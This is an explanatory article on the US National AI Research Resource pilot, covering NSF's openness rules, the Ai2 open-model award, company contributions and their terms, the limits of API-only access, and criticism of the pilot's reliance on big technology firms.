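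NSF told bidders that the centre would set security requirements while emphasising "openness, reciprocity, and transparency". Because the sentence is about security, those words probably refer to how researchers collaborate and disclose their interests. NSF required bidders to submit a plan for sharing the centre's own data with users and the public, but it set no rule on what users must release.

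NSF suggests measuring success by patents, discoveries, startups, jobs, and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge the NAIRR. Its list doesn't include released models or datasets, although the Task Force's sample metrics included a count of high-quality datasets. The list is a starting point, and bidders could propose other measures.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego won an award of $35 million over five years, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin as its partner. Bruch (2026) announced the award on 1 September 2026 in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. Bruch wrote of "open, independent foundational research", and NSF's announcement has a similar phrase, but neither mentions a requirement to release outputs.

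The centre must give NSF an updated plan for metrics six months after the award, and a plan for handling allocations and user support after twelve. The metrics plan could still easily include a count of released products. The allocations plan would be a natural place to define "to the extent possible", or to add dissemination plans to the public listing.

### When open models are what NSF is buying

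NSF has asked for more in an award separate from the NAIRR. In August 2025 it announced $75 million for a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build a "fully open suite" of models for scientists, with another $77 million from the chip company NVIDIA. The money is for open models, so Ai2 would fail to deliver the project if it kept them private.

The standard is also much more specific. Ai2 (2025) described its models as coming with the data, code, evaluations and documentation others need to modify them or retrain them from scratch. The early output largely fits that description. Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the project's own page, lists open weights, training data and training code for Molmo 2, a family of models that analyse video and images. Nine new datasets came with the models.

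Ai2 also makes an economic argument for releasing more than the final model. *Open by design* (2026) estimates from Ai2's internal research that exploratory work accounts for 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that work stays private, other laboratories pay to repeat it. Ai2 has a stake in this conclusion, and "in some cases" may cover a wide range, but the same reasoning applies to computing that the public provides through the NAIRR. A pilot team's failed runs and intermediate versions could save the next team months of work, and the later call's expectation about "all project products" arguably includes them.

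NSF could hardly hold every pilot project to Ai2's standard. Ai2 has tens of millions of dollars and staff whose job is to prepare releases, while a pilot team may have a few thousand processor hours and one graduate student. A small team could still state in its final report what it released, what it held back, and why.

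## What companies contributed and on what terms

The pilot's openness rules apply to the researchers who receive computing time or model access. The companies that supply much of it take part voluntarily. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) described the pilot as a new model based on "voluntary in-kind contributions", meaning that partners give goods and services rather than money.

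### What users receive

NSF publishes a list of what each partner offered. These are the main entries, sorted by what a user gets. (A GPU is the kind of processor that most AI models run on.)

| What the user receives | Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service |
| Computing | Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud |
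| Computing | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects |
| Computing | EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory | 100,000 GPU hours towards a foundation model for science, and help with its training software |
| Computing | Hugging Face | 100 grants for running, testing and fine-tuning models on its platform |
| API access to a closed model | OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and societal impact, and up to $250,000 for historically Black and minority-serving institutions |
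| API access to a closed model | Anthropic | Claude, for 10 researchers working on climate change |
| API access to a closed model | Microsoft | OpenAI's models, through Azure |
| Open weights | Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models, under their licences |
| Open weights, data and tools | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Models and training software, starting with the text dataset Dolma |

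NSF gives no total for the partners' contributions. Seven of the 28 partners put a dollar value on their offer, and those values add up to about $57 million, counting every "up to" amount in full. Microsoft and NVIDIA account for $50 million of that. The real total must be higher, because AWS and many others gave no dollar figure, though companies probably value credits at what a customer would pay, which is more than the credits cost them. For comparison, the Task Force wanted $750 million of public money for resources every two years.

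Computing is the contribution that leaves users the most freedom, because a team that trains a model on donated GPUs holds the weights and can publish them. Microsoft also gives pilot users access to a catalogue of over a thousand models, many of them open, and to tools for health, chemistry and materials research. For its larger machines, it prefers projects that can start at once and keep the GPUs fully busy, which favours experienced groups.

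The credits for closed models are small by comparison, but they can support many projects. Michael and Middelkoop showed applicants an example of a good request, from a team that runs a scientific data portal with about a million users a month. The team asked for $16,000 of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year, so $1 million would pay for about 60 such projects. A public data service doesn't obviously fit the purposes OpenAI named at launch, but the company may have broadened them since.

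No partner on NSF's list promised to open a model it had kept closed. Ai2 made the most generous offer, but it had already released its Dolma dataset and was about to release its language model anyway. OpenAI offered tools to help digitise large datasets that researchers can't yet use, but those datasets belong to other people. The Regenstrief Institute, a medical research organisation, offered clinical data to NAIRR Secure, which may let some researchers see records they couldn't see before but doesn't make those records public.

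### What API access rules out

For many projects, having only API access to a closed model is a serious limit.

To find out why a model refuses some harmless medical questions, a researcher could compare the numbers passing between its layers when it answers and when it refuses, then change some of them and see whether the refusal goes away. An ordinary API returns only the reply, so the researcher can do neither. This is a problem for a programme that named interpretability among its first aims. NSF separately supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, which according to Antypas lets scientists "probe and alter internals" of trillion-parameter models. But its operators need a copy of the weights, so researchers can't use it to study a closed model unless the owner cooperates.

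Replication also becomes harder once the owner retires a version of a model. Researchers can publish every prompt and reply so that others can check their analysis, but others can no longer ask the model new questions.

A team that adapts a closed model can't release the result either. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but the altered weights stay on the company's servers. The team can publish its training examples and scores. This makes it hard to meet the requirement in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), whose slides told applicants that research products "must be made openly available", without the usual "to the extent possible". A team that fine-tuned Llama could comply by publishing the weights under Meta's licence, an option it would not have with one of OpenAI's closed models.

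For some questions, a closed model is still the right one to study. If millions of people ask ChatGPT for tax advice, a test of how often it gets the answer wrong has to use ChatGPT. Researchers can also work on someone else's servers without using a closed model. According to Lockwood's notes on a talk Antypas gave in September 2024, the chip company Groq lets researchers run their own models on its hardware.

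Some projects need more than open weights. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* page, a team from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute used pilot resources to build Hubble, an open-source tool for studying how language models memorise text. Such research is much easier when researchers know exactly what text the model was trained on, information that open weights don't provide. Of the partners in the table, Ai2 was the clearest about also supplying training data.

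### Whose terms apply

Providers set many of the conditions themselves. The NAIRR Pilot told applicants that eligibility, privacy and security conditions vary by resource. Restrictions on what users may do with a model also seem to vary by resource.

Meta gave the clearest terms, offering to support research on Llama "consistent with applicable model licenses", so pilot users get the same licence as everyone else. When the pilot opened, that was the Llama 2 licence, which let people modify and share the model but barred them from using its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta relaxed that restriction in July 2024 with Llama 3.1.

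OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in early 2024 also barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. The companies' entries in NSF's list include no exemption for pilot users. The terms restrict building models, not publishing findings, so they don't conflict with the pilot's rule that results be open. They could still stop a common kind of academic project, in which a team uses a large closed model to label 50,000 examples and then trains a small open model on the labels. Whether a small university model "competes" with a commercial one is debatable, and a cautious university lawyer might advise against releasing it.

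### How companies take part in matching

At least two peer reviewers judge each proposal, and a committee then matches the successful ones to resources. Michael and Middelkoop told applicants that the committee includes representatives from every resource provider and may change the amount or type of resource a team requested. The NAIRR Pilot had warned applicants in the first call to leave out proprietary information because staff from several participating sites would read their requests.

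There are good practical reasons to give companies seats on the committee, since a provider's engineers know whether a job will run on their machines and how much capacity is free. But a company may also learn about research on its own products before the research begins. For example, a team that plans to show that a company's model leaks personal data has to explain how in its proposal.

Applicants can ask to be hidden from non-government partners, but only if they request government-funded resources alone. This works for a team training its own model on a university supercomputer, but not for the team in the example, which needs credits for the closed model it wants to test. Michael and Middelkoop don't say in their briefing whether a provider can turn down a project that reviewers have approved. If it can, a researcher critical of the company is safest paying for API access from a grant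 without telling the company about the project.

### Microsoft's 2025 offer

In 2025 the pilot added "Deep Partnerships", in which a company works closely with a few selected projects. Areas, deadlines and review timelines vary by partner.

Microsoft invited proposals on drug discovery, materials discovery and chip design between 1 August and 15 September 2025. According to the University of Central Florida (UCF) notice *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), Microsoft would support up to three projects with up to $3.5 million each in Azure credits. *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, from the health-research AI programme AIM-AHEAD, gives the same figure but doesn't specify that it is per project. By UCF's figures, the offer was worth up to $10.5 million, over half of Microsoft's original pledge, but neither notice makes clear whether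 the credits were in addition to that pledge. Teams had to spend the credits by 15 June 2026, and Microsoft's *How to apply* page now lists the call as closed.

The conditions on openness were close to the pilot's own, and teams also had to give follow-up interviews about their experience. Microsoft gave large sums and chose its own topics, but it did not ask for secrecy. The projects also received Microsoft Discovery, the company's platform of AI agents for research, which can create a technical limit on openness. A team that builds its method around the platform can publish everything it wrote, but readers may still need to be Microsoft customers to run it.

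### Partners that joined, left or paused

Groq had joined the original 25 non-government partners by September 2024. According to NSF, Voltage Park, a cloud company, became the 27th partner in 2025 and contributed one million GPU hours. Lexset, which makes software for generating artificial data, brings NSF's list to 28.

Google may have left the pilot, whose home page did not list it in May 2026. NSF still listed Google in July, among everyone who had committed during the pilot phase. The home page also left out Voltage Park and Lexset, so it may just have been out of date.

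Companies pausing their contributions has mattered more than companies leaving. Michael and Middelkoop listed NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, AWS and Google Cloud as "on pause" in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues still listed all three that way in January 2026. Projects may have used up the donated time. DGX Cloud was the largest single contribution with a stated dollar value. Azure, IBM and Voltage Park were still available, but a researcher who had planned a second project around DGX Cloud would have had to move it or wait.

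### The 2021 argument against company clouds

Two research institutes that study the social effects of technology had warned about this kind of dependence before the Task Force wrote its plan. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) argued as follows in a joint comment:

1. AI advanced after the early 2010s because a few companies had huge amounts of computing and data, and not because of scientific breakthroughs.
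2. In the short or medium term, nobody independent of those companies could build and maintain computing on the scale required. The NAIRR would therefore have to license it from them.
3. The companies supply tools and working environments as well as machines, and these shape how people do research.
4. Public spending on their services would expand the companies' infrastructure and entrench their dominance.
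5. Regulators and the public would then find it harder to restrain them.

The institutes concluded that the Task Force should recommend against shared infrastructure altogether. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, research on AI's social effects and public control of the technology. Some of their objections, including the environmental cost of large models and the privacy of government data, apply no matter who owns the computers.

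For the second step they quoted John Etchemendy, a supporter of the NAIRR and a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who had told *Science* that a purpose-built supercomputer centre "would be obsolete within a few years" and that the innovation was happening in the commercial clouds. They also pointed out that the National Security Commission on AI, an early advocate of the NAIRR, included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft acknowledges that the executive who announced its pledge in *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) had sat on the commission and helped propose an early version of the NAIRR. This suggests that the companies expected the NAIRR to suit them, though it doesn't make the NAIRR a bad idea.

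The first step is overstated, since researchers also had to invent better methods, but the argument requires only that computing and data matter a great deal. The second step has held up worst. By the end of March 2025, according to Antypas, federal agencies' resources were supporting 266 projects and companies' resources were supporting 172, with some projects counted in both. In January 2026, five university systems on the pilot's list had 1,360 NVIDIA H100-class GPUs between them. That is tiny beside a commercial data centre, but enough for most academic work. The universities still depend on NVIDIA for chips, but they own their machines, so no supplier can pause them.

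AI Now and Data & Society expected the government to pay the companies, but in the pilot the companies donated their services, so the complaint about subsidy doesn't apply, at least for now. Donating can still be good business if students learn on a company's platform and later pay for it. A researcher who relies on donated services has less security than one who pays, because a paying customer has a contract.

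When the National AI Research Resource pilot launched, a climate scientist could get access to Claude through it, but a scholar studying Claude's effect on the job market apparently could not. Anthropic had made that choice before reviewers saw any proposals.

### Later criticism and the replies

AI Now kept up its opposition after the pilot opened. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, told Marketplace in *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that she was sceptical of the programme's goals. The piece also reported critics' fears that taxpayers' money would end up with Big Tech. *The Steep Cost of Capture*, a 2021 paper by AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker, had made the broader case. Whittaker likened the companies' hold on academic AI to the US military's earlier influence over science, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*.

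Others wanted to keep NAIRR but add more public computing. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* argued that the pilot had only enough funding to share existing GPUs more widely, and that it should open up machines at universities, regional facilities and national laboratories. This would address much of the worry about corporate power, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think the government shouldn't promote large-scale AI at all.

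The Task Force proposed a mix of public and commercial providers so that no single firm could dictate terms to the programme. The pilot has both kinds of provider but lacks the public money that was meant to pay for them.

NSF has defended the pilot as a first step, calling it a proof of concept "to ignite the level of investment needed" for the full version in *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. Donations were also the quickest way to meet the 90-day deadline, and Axios' *NSF launches AI research hub* (2024) reported "little appetite in Congress to spend more money" at the time. About 14 months after the launch, Antypas counted 350 approved projects and said the partnership offered a much richer range of resources and expertise than a public-only programme. She is not a neutral judge, but she is right about closed models, since no public body could have supplied Claude or GPT-4o.

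The defence that the pilot was only a "first step" has weakened with time. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent (Government Executive, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, 2026) without the investment it was supposed to prompt. In its call for an operations centre, NSF ruled out paying the centre to buy or run the hardware that researchers use, or to hold competitions for choosing resources. The centre will coordinate whatever resources agencies and companies provide.

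The best hope for less dependence on companies is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, a separate project on which NSF is spending about $457 million. Antypas expected it to start operating in fiscal year 2027. Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas centre, told Bruch that it would provide the computing NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale". The facility's budget is about eight times the value that companies put on their contributions to the pilot, although NAIRR users will have to share the machine with other American researchers.
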